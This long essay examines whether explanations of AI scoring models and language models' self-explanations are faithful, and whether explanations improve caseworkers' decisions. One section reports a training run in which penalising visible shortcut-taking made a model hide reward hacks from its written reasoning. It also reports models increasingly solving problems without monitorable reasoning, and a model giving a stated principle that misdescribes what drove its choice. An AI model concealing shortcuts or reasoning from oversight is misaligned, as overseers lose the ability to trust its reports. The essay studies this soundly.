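Most scoring models can't run with a blank field. To get a score for "age alone", the software has to fill in the months field, and more than one choice is reasonable. It can keep the man's age, insert the months of jobseekers of every age in turn, and average the scores. Or it can insert only the months of other 52-year-olds, who have had more time to be unemployed than the average jobseeker.

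Suppose the second choice makes the age-only score 0.62 instead of 0.50 and leaves the other three scores unchanged. Age now adds 0.22 if it comes first and 0.12 if it comes last, so its share is 0.17. Months unemployed adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes last, so its share is 0.15. Age is now listed as the main reason for the score, although the model, the man and the 72% are the same. If he complained of age discrimination, the office could print either list and truthfully say it came from SHAP.

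Inserting values from everybody creates people who cannot exist, such as a 19-year-old with ten years of past unemployment, and the scores for these people affect the result. Inserting values only from similar people avoids this, but it can give credit to a fact the model never uses. If a model used only months unemployed, the explanation would still give age a share of the score, because age helps predict months unemployed. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two approaches agree only when the facts are independent of one another, which they rarely are in an employment office. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using values from similar people, and offer values from everybody as a way to simplify the calculation.

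An explanation can also change with the form in which a fact enters the model. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a model on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000. Patel then replaced exact ages with the midpoints of age bands and explained the model's output for the same 120 people each time. In all six versions of the test, SHAP's attribution for age changed more than it did when Patel just reran SHAP. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. LIME's attribution for age changed by more than its rerun noise in only two versions, partly because LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs. The measure of fit that Ribeiro and colleagues recommend stayed almost constant while LIME's attributions shifted, so it would not have revealed the change.

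Patel also found that the ranking of the facts hardly changed, and the top three were typically the same. A caseworker can therefore rely more on which facts are at the top of the list than on the difference between 11 points and 14. Some of the change in the figures may be real, since the model also received the banded ages.

### When methods disagree

Rankings are less reliable when the office changes the explanation method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work. Of these, 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all of them thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable, but most expected the methods to agree on the most important facts, their order, and whether each one raised or lowered the output.

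Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the importance of the seven facts in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally greater on a German credit dataset with 20 facts per person, and it tended to increase with the model's complexity. However, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which regions of a photograph mattered. In a separate study of how people settle such disagreements, 86% of responses amounted to either a rule of thumb, such as using a favourite method, or not knowing.

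Part of the disagreement is harmless because LIME and SHAP correctly measure different things. Suppose the model that adds 12 points at age 50 scores a man of 58. If LIME uses only copies of him a few years older or younger, its coefficient for age is near zero, because no small change in his age would alter his score. SHAP gives age a positive share because it compares him with an average jobseeker, who may be 35. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two methods is right, and they want researchers to report the choices behind every attribution. That would help an auditor, but a caseworker sees one list without those choices and will probably read it as *the* reason for the score.

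An office could run several explanation methods and see whether they agree. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares explanations visually, treats agreement as better evidence that a pattern is not an artefact of one technique. Agreement doesn't show that the model has learned a correct relationship.

The same explanation method can rank facts differently after the office retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when facts are correlated, no ranking can at once describe each trained model correctly, stay the same after retraining and put every fact in order. If two facts are equally useful and strongly related, which one ranks higher is a matter of chance. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Averaging over 25 or more models brought reversals below 1%, but the average shows facts it can't separate as tied.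 These results apply to a fact's importance across all cases, not to one person's list. For individual predictions, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models can agree on the prediction and still have different SHAP attributions. In both situations, each explanation may be completely faithful to its own model.

### What nobody can infer from an attribution

People usually want to know how a score would change if an input changed, but an attribution doesn't show this. "Age, plus 32 points" can be misread as meaning that a higher age gives a higher score. Suppose two models use only age, and each has an average score of 0.40 and gives a 52-year-old man 0.72. SHAP attributes 0.32 to age in both. But risk rises every year until retirement in one model, while in the other it peaks at 48 and then falls. The man's next birthday would raise his score under the first model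 and lower it under the second, even though the explanation is the same for both.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. SHAP depends partly on the model's scores for people very unlike the man, so changing those scores can give his attribution any value without changing how the model scores people like him. Someone who has only the attribution therefore can't be sure of doing better than guessing whether a small increase in a fact's value would raise or lower the score, or whether the model responds to that fact at all.

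The theorem covers attribution methods that meet two conditions. The attributions must add up to the difference between the score and the average, and when a model is a sum of separate terms, each fact's attribution must depend only on its own term. SHAP meets both conditions. The theorem also requires that the facts can take many values and that the type of model is flexible enough to behave very differently in different regions, as neural networks are. It does not apply to linear models, because they behave the same way everywhere.

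The result is also a worst case, and a model trained on real jobseekers might behave better than those in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tried to predict the networks' behaviour from attributions. With SHAP, the predictions were close to guessing almost everywhere. LIME and some other local methods did much better on some of the tabular data, but there was no way to know in advance when they would. They recommend querying the model repeatedly, as in Felten's rerun test. One run with the age changed to 53 would answer the question about the man's next birthday, but a guarantee for every combination of changes would take many more. Checking whether a fairly smooth model is sensitive to small changes in ten facts could take about 20,000 runs.

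Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some model behaviour that the score alone does not. By that definition, SHAP explanations of a decision tree are uninformative if the tree may have any number of levels, and collecting more of them doesn't help. They become informative if the reader knows that the tree has only a few levels. The office could therefore improve its explanations by also saying how complex the model is.

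The test is strict because it counts only what the reader can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations together could support probable conclusions, and they think explanations remain useful for exploring data and finding bugs, as LIME was with the newsgroup messages. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for some extremely simple functions when facts are correlated, and proposes attributions to groups of facts instead. In the worked example, the way the software fills in the gaps changes the split between age and months unemployed, but not their total of 0.32.

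All of these results can occur without bad faith, but a model's owner can also deliberately make its explanations look innocent.

### Attributions, counterfactuals and causes

An attribution of 21 points for past unemployment doesn't mean that past unemployment keeps the man out of work. It may do so, if employers avoid people with gaps in their records. But poor health that the file doesn't mention may instead have caused the earlier unemployment and may now make it harder for him to find a job. The model would return the same score in either case. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods measure associations, and that reading these as causes requires assumptions researchers rarely state.

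An explanation can also misstate what goes into the score. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to imitate COMPAS scores. The imitation depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so an imitation could use race to reproduce the scores of a model that never receives it. Black defendants might still get higher scores on average, which would be a good reason to criticise COMPAS but would not show that it uses race.

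Counterfactuals can also mislead people who act on them, because other inputs may change in the meantime. The qualification would lower the man's score to 58% only if he already had it today. If the course takes ten months, he will be 53 by the end of it and have ten more months of unemployment on his record, and the model might then return 69%.

In a complex model, the output can switch back if the person's record differs even slightly from the one in the counterfactual, as Günther and colleagues show with an example. They also prove that a counterfactual is always informative if it is guaranteed to be the nearest record with a different outcome, because every closer record must then share the original outcome. The software used in practice searches for a close record but can't guarantee that it is the nearest. Rudin adds that the smallest change may differ from person to person. A loan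 applicant told that $1,000 less debt would have been enough may find that harder to achieve than a change the software counted as larger.

### The case for interpretable models

Rudin would avoid most of this by not using opaque models for important decisions. An explanation that was right in every case would reproduce the whole model, so the office could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the caseworker can't tell which.

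Her main example is again COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A program that searches for short lists of rules produced a model that predicts arrest within two years if any of three things is true:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20;
- the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- the person has more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this was about as accurate as COMPAS. It is also less prone to clerical mistakes. If staff entered each of 130 factors wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one error.

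The usual objection to simple models is that they predict less well. Lundberg and Lee write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, which is why they wanted a way to explain them. Peters accepts the objection for the sake of argument but sympathises with Rudin, who calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods' predictive performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions more than the choice of method did.

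Rudin's evidence is good but fairly narrow. Human experts designed COMPAS, so three rules that match it might not match the best possible machine-learning model. But she also cites comparisons in which simple and complex methods predicted reoffending about equally well. The grid result comes from one project. She accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision, though she thinks some forms of interpretability are possible there without losing accuracy. An employment office's records are mostly the kind of data her argument fits best.

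If the office scores 2,000 people a year, a points table that is one percentage point less accurate would make 20 more wrong recommendations. It would still be the better choice if being able to read it let caseworkers correct more than 20 additional wrong recommendations a year. Whether people do decide better with a model they can follow has to be tested in experiments.

Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the organisation must prove that no such model exists, and predicts that opaque models would then rarely, if ever, be used for these decisions. Rudin's weaker proposal seems more practical. It would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are, so the office would know how much accuracy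 it was gaining from the opaque one. Interpretable models take more expert time and more difficult computation to build, and a company can't easily charge for each use of three rules that anyone can copy, so suppliers have little reason to look for them unless somebody asks.

Correlated facts are a problem for points tables too. Caraker and colleagues find the most extreme imbalance between such facts in Lasso, a common method for fitting short formulas, which can keep one of two related facts and drop the other. One year's table might give points for age and none for past unemployment, and the next year's might do the opposite. Each table would describe its own calculation exactly, but a jobseeker who compared them could reasonably ask whether his age or his past unemployment had counted against him.

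A points table also cannot process interview notes. The office would need a language model for that, and it would then matter whether the model's explanations of its own outputs are true.

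## Are language models' accounts of their own answers true?

The language model that read the warehouse worker's file recommended intensive support, citing the loss of local warehouse jobs and his lack of a qualification. Both points may be true but have had little influence on the recommendation. Perhaps the model responded mainly to his age, and would not have recommended intensive support for a man of 35 with an otherwise identical file.

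### Why a fluent explanation can be false

A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, picking a likely continuation of the text so far. It writes the recommendation first, then adds reasons that are a likely continuation of the file, the question and the recommendation. Nothing in this process forces the reasons to match the calculation that produced the recommendation. The model has learned from many texts about why older workers struggle to find jobs, so it could write a sensible case for supporting this man whatever the recommendation was based on.

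The opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls language models' self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful". It argues that a model has no access to the processes that generate its outputs, so its explanation is unlikely to be real introspection. It adds that asking for reasons can change the answer itself, and that models tend to agree with their users, so they may give the reasons a user expects.

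The claim that a model has no access to how it reached its answer seems too strong. While a model writes its reasons, it can still draw on the internal calculations it made when it read the file. Researchers have to measure whether it uses those calculations to describe itself correctly. They had to do the same with people, who can give confident reasons for choices they never made.

### Changing a fact to test the explanation

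Nobody has a readable list of a language model's true reasons to compare with the ones it writes. Researchers can still test whether an explanation leads to correct predictions. For the man's file, the test would go like this:

1. The model reads the file, and the tester keeps its recommendation and its explanation.
2. The tester changes a fact, such as his age from 52 to 35.
3. Someone who has read the explanation predicts what the model will recommend for the changed file.
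4. The tester gives the changed file to the model in a new conversation, where it can't see its earlier answer, and compares the result with the prediction.

The explanation mentioned only warehouse jobs and qualifications, so a reader would expect the model to recommend support for the 35-year-old too. If the model doesn't, age affected its recommendation and the explanation left that out.

A correct prediction proves less, because the reader might have made it without the explanation. If the tester changes only the name of the man's street, nearly everyone will expect the same recommendation. A fair test therefore compares readers who see the explanation with readers who see only the answer.

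In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Their seven datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees who leave their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. They took 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each dataset and turned the records into short written descriptions. Outside the moral dilemmas, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two facts, and both came from real records. Using real records avoids the impossible people that SHAP can create when it fills in missing facts.

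Their measure is the *normalized simulatability gain*, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

Accuracy here means how often an observer correctly predicts the model's answer to the second case. Suppose observers are right 70% of the time when they see only the model's first answer, and 79% of the time when they also see its explanation. The gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. The observers made 30 mistakes per 100 predictions without the explanation and 21 with it, so the explanation removed 30% of their mistakes. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it made the predictions worse.

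### What the observers learned

Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. GPT-5.2's gain was 34.7%. Explanations from very small models helped least, but among the commercial models there was no clear trend with size. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference.

This is good evidence that self-explanations are informative. But observers who had read them still predicted only 70% to 82% of the answers correctly, depending on the model, compared with 64% to 75% for observers who had not.

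The gain also depended heavily on the subject. Averaged over the models, it was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. All the Gemma 3 models had negative gains on the dilemmas, so observers would have done better to ignore what those models wrote. The datasets differ in many ways, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues warn against reading much into the comparison. Still, choosing who gets one of a few places in intensive support is partly a moral decision, so the office shouldn't assume the diabetes figure applies there.

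The observers were five other language models, not people. Explanations helped the weaker observers more. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4% to 84.2%. The observers too often predicted that a changed fact would change the answer. Explanations reduced these false alarms by roughly a third to a half, which accounts for some of the gain. Caseworkers may not make this error and may make others, so the gain for people could be higher or lower.

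### Does a model know something special about itself?

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, even one written without any knowledge of the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. If models have no special knowledge of their own decisions, the replacement should help the observer just as much.

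| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.) The model's own explanation did better than another model's in all five families, even when the other model was stronger. This is evidence against the claim that a model can't report anything about its own processes. Some of the advantage may come from access to reasoning that the model wrote before it answered, but the Gemma 3 models don't write such reasoning and still had a small advantage.

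I find the middle column more striking. Another model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, although that model had no inside knowledge. Most of what an observer learned seems to have been general knowledge about which facts a competent system would probably consider in a case like this. An experienced caseworker may already know much of that.

### When explanations mislead everybody

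Mayne, Kang and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading it. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. The definition doesn't require the explanation to have caused the mistakes, and some observers may have guessed wrong without it.

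In one of the moral dilemmas, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight ahead. It wrote that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men, even though its stated principle still required going straight ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

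This failure would worry a public authority, because the principle sounds neutral but the sex of the victims changed the answer. It does not seem typical, though. When the task was to predict income, explanations were misleading no more often for pairs that differed in sex, race or age than for other pairs. They were misleading more often when education or occupation changed, which a model has good reason to use. Mayne, Kang and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations mostly reflect a difficulty in describing how the model uses relevant facts, and do not usually conceal a social bias. Such explanations could still mislead a jobseeker about how their education counted.

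### Asking what would have changed the answer

A caseworker could also ask the model for a counterfactual explanation, which is a harder test because the model has to name a specific change.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models' accounts of what would have changed their answers. In one example, a model predicts that a man of 60 with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease, and then writes that it would have predicted a low risk at 110. The researchers used simplified cases with two to four facts and ran each model on every possible combination. They therefore knew exactly where its answer changed, and could check whether the change it proposed was large enough and whether a smaller one would also have worked.

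When the models were not told to keep the change small, they nearly always proposed one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 had to change descriptions of houses so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million. In 46% of cases it proposed the largest house the data allowed, with four floors, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and 10,000 square feet. Similarly, a model could truthfully write that it would not have recommended support if the man were 25 and had two degrees, but he would learn almost nothing from that.

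When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually proposed one that was too small. On the income task, the share of proposals that changed the answer fell from 97% to 36%, averaged over the models. Across all the tasks, the models found a smallest possible change only 15% of the time, and no model did so more than 32% of the time on any task. Unstable answers can't explain this, because when the researchers retested one model's failed proposals on the income task under 50 rewordings of the question, 91% failed every time.

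Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten open models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences just enough to change how the model itself classified them. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models also changed more of the words that human annotators had marked as important.

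Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, by contrast, saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The two findings probably differ less than they seem to. Kalyvas and colleagues included models with only about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the smallest in the 2025 tests had 27 billion, so size may matter mainly among smaller models. Kalyvas and colleagues also counted any edit that changed the answer as faithful. They measured how close the edited text stayed to the original, but could not check whether a smaller edit would also have changed the answer.

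With one of the prompts they tested, the model first had to identify the main reasons for its answer and then edit those parts of the text. Its edits became smaller and closer to what the annotators had marked, so they looked better, but they changed the model's answer less often. An office that chose its prompt by asking caseworkers which explanations they preferred could end up with less faithful ones.

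These failures are compatible with the gains that Mayne, Kang and colleagues found. An observer can make better predictions after learning that a model gives weight to age and blood pressure, even if the model's explanation gives the wrong blood pressure for the point at which its answer would change. A self-explanation is therefore more believable when it names a broad factor than when it gives a threshold.

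### Are these tests fair to language models?

Herrewijnen and colleagues object that the usual tests of faithfulness were not designed for language models. One of their reasons is that a model's answers can vary from run to run, which weakens any test based on a single rerun.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues estimated how much inconsistent answers affected their results. They ran two of the models many times on each question and calculated how well an observer would do by always predicting the model's most common answer. That observer would reach a gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while real observers with explanations reached 35.6% and 34.9%. Inconsistent answers therefore account for about a third of Qwen's distance from a perfect gain and about a seventh of Gemma's. The researchers also note that a faithful explanation would include any uncertainty about the answer, and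 that they never saw an explanation that did.

Another objection is that tiny changes in wording, perhaps even removing a comma, can change a model's answer. A tester who rewrites a sentence to change the man's age may therefore be measuring the effect of the rewording rather than the change in age. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found similar gains of 26% to 30% with three differently worded prompts, but they tried this with only one model and three datasets.

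Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that deleting or editing parts of the input is misleading. A model may answer from general knowledge when the relevant facts are gone, as when it still classifies a review as positive after a tester has removed every positive word. Edited text can also be so unnatural that the model refuses to answer or reacts to the oddness. They accept that an unchanged answer can itself be evidence against an explanation, because an explanation that cites certain words looks doubtful if the answer stays the same without them.

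These are good reasons to distrust a single rerun on a clumsily edited file, but weaker reasons to distrust a test with thousands of real cases. Even a perfect score on that test, however, would show only that the explanation helps people predict the model's answers, which it can do without naming the true cause. For example, if a model responds to the number of years since someone left school and its explanation cites age, readers will still predict most of its answers correctly.

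### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model can use this working to produce its answer, which makes the working look more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards. But the working may be incomplete, and the answer may not have depended on it.

A model's working isn't clearly more informative than its explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues compared the two for the Qwen 3 models, and observers predicted better from the explanation. The important points may have been harder to find in the working, which averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanation.

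Training can also change what a model writes more than what it does. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts, which are ways to get a good score without properly doing the task. For example, a model might write a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the penalty accidentally affected the model's written reasoning as well.

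Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in Cheng's forum posts (*Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026), found that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

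Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that shortcuts were becoming rare. An employment office could create the same problem by having a model retrained until its reasoning no longer mentioned age, because age might still influence the model's answers. The office would benefit from asking its supplier whether anyone has trained the model based on how its reasoning looks.

Models also need to write out their working less than they used to. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the institute's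 researchers report that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

This will probably continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at OpenAI, found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's internal design have the same effect. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a press report that Astra would use one such change, called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

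A recommendation about one jobseeker probably requires much less reasoning than a 40-minute maths problem. A strong model may therefore reach its recommendation before writing any reasoning, and what it then writes may have no effect on the recommendation. The written reasoning may still be true, but its length and care are not evidence that the model needed it.

### What an official may infer

The caseworker can read the model's explanation as claims about the man and the district, and check them by looking at local vacancies and asking him about his qualifications. If the claims are true, and relevant under the office's rules, they are reasons to offer him a place, whether or not they influenced the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to evaluate. They also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation,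 which is hard to reconcile with that advice. The caseworker can safely act on an argument she has checked, provided she doesn't assume that it describes how the model works.

The explanation is weaker evidence about the model itself. She can reasonably guess that the missing qualification made some difference, since explanations help observers on average. But she can't conclude that age made no difference just because the explanation doesn't mention it. And if the model writes that it would not have recommended support for a man of 47, she shouldn't repeat this to the jobseeker until somebody has run the file through the model with that age.

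The office can learn more by testing the model repeatedly than she can from one explanation. Suppose it runs the man's file 50 times unchanged and 50 times with his age changed from 52 to 35, and the model recommends support 46 times at 52 and 21 times at 35. Age clearly matters to the recommendation, even if none of the 100 explanations mentions it. If the counts were 46 and 44, the office would have no good evidence that this change of age matters for this man, though it might matter for somebody else.

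## Do explanations make people's decisions more accurate?

A caseworker may make better decisions with an explanation that is partly wrong, and a completely faithful one may not change her decisions at all. To test whether explanations improve accuracy, researchers give people cases with known answers, show explanations to some participants, and count how many cases each person gets right. Some studies report clear benefits and others report none, partly because they compared explained recommendations with different baselines.

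### Three comparisons

Suppose the office tries out its system on 100 old cases for which it knows the right decision:

| Who decides | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers without AI | 65 |
| Caseworkers who see the recommendation | 71 |
| Caseworkers who see the recommendation and an explanation | 77 |
| The model alone | 80 |

A supplier could truthfully advertise that caseworkers make 12 more correct decisions with AI recommendations and explanations than without AI. But the recommendations alone account for 6 of those, and the explanations add the other 6. Caseworkers with explanations still make 3 fewer correct decisions than the model alone, which here is more accurate than caseworkers alone.

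The comparison with no AI helps an office decide whether to buy the system. The comparison with an unexplained recommendation helps it decide whether to add explanations, and only this comparison isolates their effect, because nothing else differs between the groups. The comparison with the better of person or AI alone shows whether combining them improves on both. An authority that must keep a person in charge can't switch to the model alone, but it may still want to know how many correct decisions it loses by keeping a person in charge.

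### How accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors

For a yes-or-no decision, three numbers determine how accurate a person is with AI advice:

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

- p is the share of recommendations that are right.
- a is how often the person follows a right recommendation.
- b is how often the person follows a wrong one.

The term p·a covers the right recommendations she follows, and the rest covers the wrong ones she rejects. With only two options, rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one. In the office's test, p is 0.8. Suppose caseworkers who saw only the recommendation followed 75% of the right ones and 45% of the wrong ones. They would then have made 60 right decisions by following the system and 11 by overruling it, which gives the 71 in the table.

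An explanation might make every recommendation more persuasive without helping anyone tell right recommendations from wrong ones, so that a and b both rise by the same amount, d. Accuracy then changes by p·d − (1 − p)·d, or d(2p − 1). If d is 0.1, accuracy rises by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, from 71% to 77%, but the caseworkers catch 9 of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of 11.

The same explanation lowers accuracy wherever the model is usually wrong. Suppose the software still treats blank qualification fields as "none", and its recommendations for people with foreign certificates are right only 40% of the time. For them, accuracy changes by 0.1 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.02, falling from 63% to 61%. The office's overall accuracy could still rise, even though decisions get worse for the jobseekers who most needed somebody to notice a mistake.

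Accuracy is also a weak measure of how well caseworkers catch errors. With a better explanation that lowered b from 45% to 35% without changing a, they would catch 13 errors instead of 11. Accuracy would rise by 2 points, a third of the gain from the merely persuasive explanation. An office that chose between the two on accuracy would pick the persuasive one.

### Two experiments from the inside

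In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) recruited 300 people through a crowdwork website and divided them into six groups of 50. Half read short descriptions of defendants from the COMPAS data and predicted whether each had reoffended within two years. The others read census records and predicted whether each person had a high or low income. For each task, one group had no AI, one saw an AI prediction, and one saw the prediction with a short rule listing facts that were enough on their own to produce it.

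Each participant did 10 practice cases and then 50 real ones, and learned after each case whether the answer was right. On the census task, where the AI was right about 84% of the time, people did better with its predictions than without them. Adding the explanation made no statistically significant difference. On the COMPAS task, where the AI was right about 69% of the time, people did about equally well with no AI, with predictions alone, and with predictions and explanations. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but explanations did not noticeably help them tell the two apart. Of the 200 participants who had AI help, only 14 were more accurate than the AI, and 4 of those had seen explanations.

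On the census task, people who saw explanations were clearly more accurate than people with no AI. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that, without a group that saw only the AI's predictions, they could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that explanations improve decisions.

People can improve just by deferring to an AI that is more accurate than they are. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier experiments had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone beat both the person and the best team. They therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants. The participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase that gain. Explanations made people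 more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so both a and b in the formula went up.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes the review data and concludes that the explanations contained little useful information that participants lacked, which may be why they didn't help. A reader who can see that a beer review is full of praise learns nothing when the software highlights the word "delicious". In a different experiment, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions about which texts were deceptive. Most people don't know which words are typical of a fake review, so highlighting them may tell readers something new.

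### The average effect

A single experiment is usually too small to show whether explanations improve accuracy. If they improve it by about a tenth of a standard deviation, researchers need roughly 1,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and Alufaisan's groups had 50 people each. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate the average effect more precisely.

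Haag combined 33 studies from 27 articles. The comparison of explained AI advice with no AI covered 4,589 participants, and the comparison with unexplained AI advice covered 7,706. In every task, participants chose between given answers. Each participant worked under only one condition, so nobody carried over what they had learned in another condition.

The results are standardized mean differences, which are the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much accuracy varies from person to person. To convert them to percentage points, the last column below assumes a standard deviation of 10 points, a round number close to the roughly 11 points among Alufaisan's participants.

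| What Haag compared | Standardized difference | Approximate gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice with no AI | 0.52 | 5.2 |
| Explained with unexplained advice, all studies | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| The same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| The same, studies with some concerns | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| The same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 2.8 |

Most of the benefit of explained advice therefore comes from the advice itself. An effect of 0.09 is very small. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would be more accurate than a randomly chosen person without them about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. With an effect of 0.52, it would be 64 times in 100. If the gain of 0.9 percentage points carried over to an office that scores 2,000 people a year, its caseworkers would get about 18 more decisions right each year.

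Even those 18 may not mean that people caught more errors. If 80% of recommendations are right, people can gain 0.9 percentage points in accuracy by following all recommendations, right or wrong, 1.5 points more often (0.015 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.009). Readers can't tell from the average alone whether this happened or people's judgment improved.

The estimate may also be too high. Haag rated each study with a standard checklist for randomised trials, including how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they excluded participants afterwards. Seventeen studies had a low risk of bias, twelve raised some concerns, and four had a high risk. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits from explanations. Without the four high-risk studies, the average effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

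For studies at low risk of bias, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.14. The true average effect could be slight harm, zero, or a gain of over one percentage point, but it is unlikely to be large. The benefit of explained advice over no AI is better supported, since the low-risk studies showed an even larger effect for that comparison (0.62).

Haag's meta-analysis found no clear difference between kinds of explanation. Compared with unexplained advice, the average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. Only the effect for attributions was significantly different from zero, but the three effects were not significantly different from one another, so these results give an office no reason to prefer attributions. Haag thinks the fit between an explanation and the task may matter more than its kind, which is plausible,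 but the meta-analysis did not test it.

An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), had almost the same results. It estimated the effect of explained advice at 0.59 compared with no help and 0.07 compared with unexplained advice, and the second effect was not statistically significant. Both meta-analyses include some of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They also classify displays of the AI's confidence differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted them as explanations, while Haag's unexplained advice sometimes included a confidence score.

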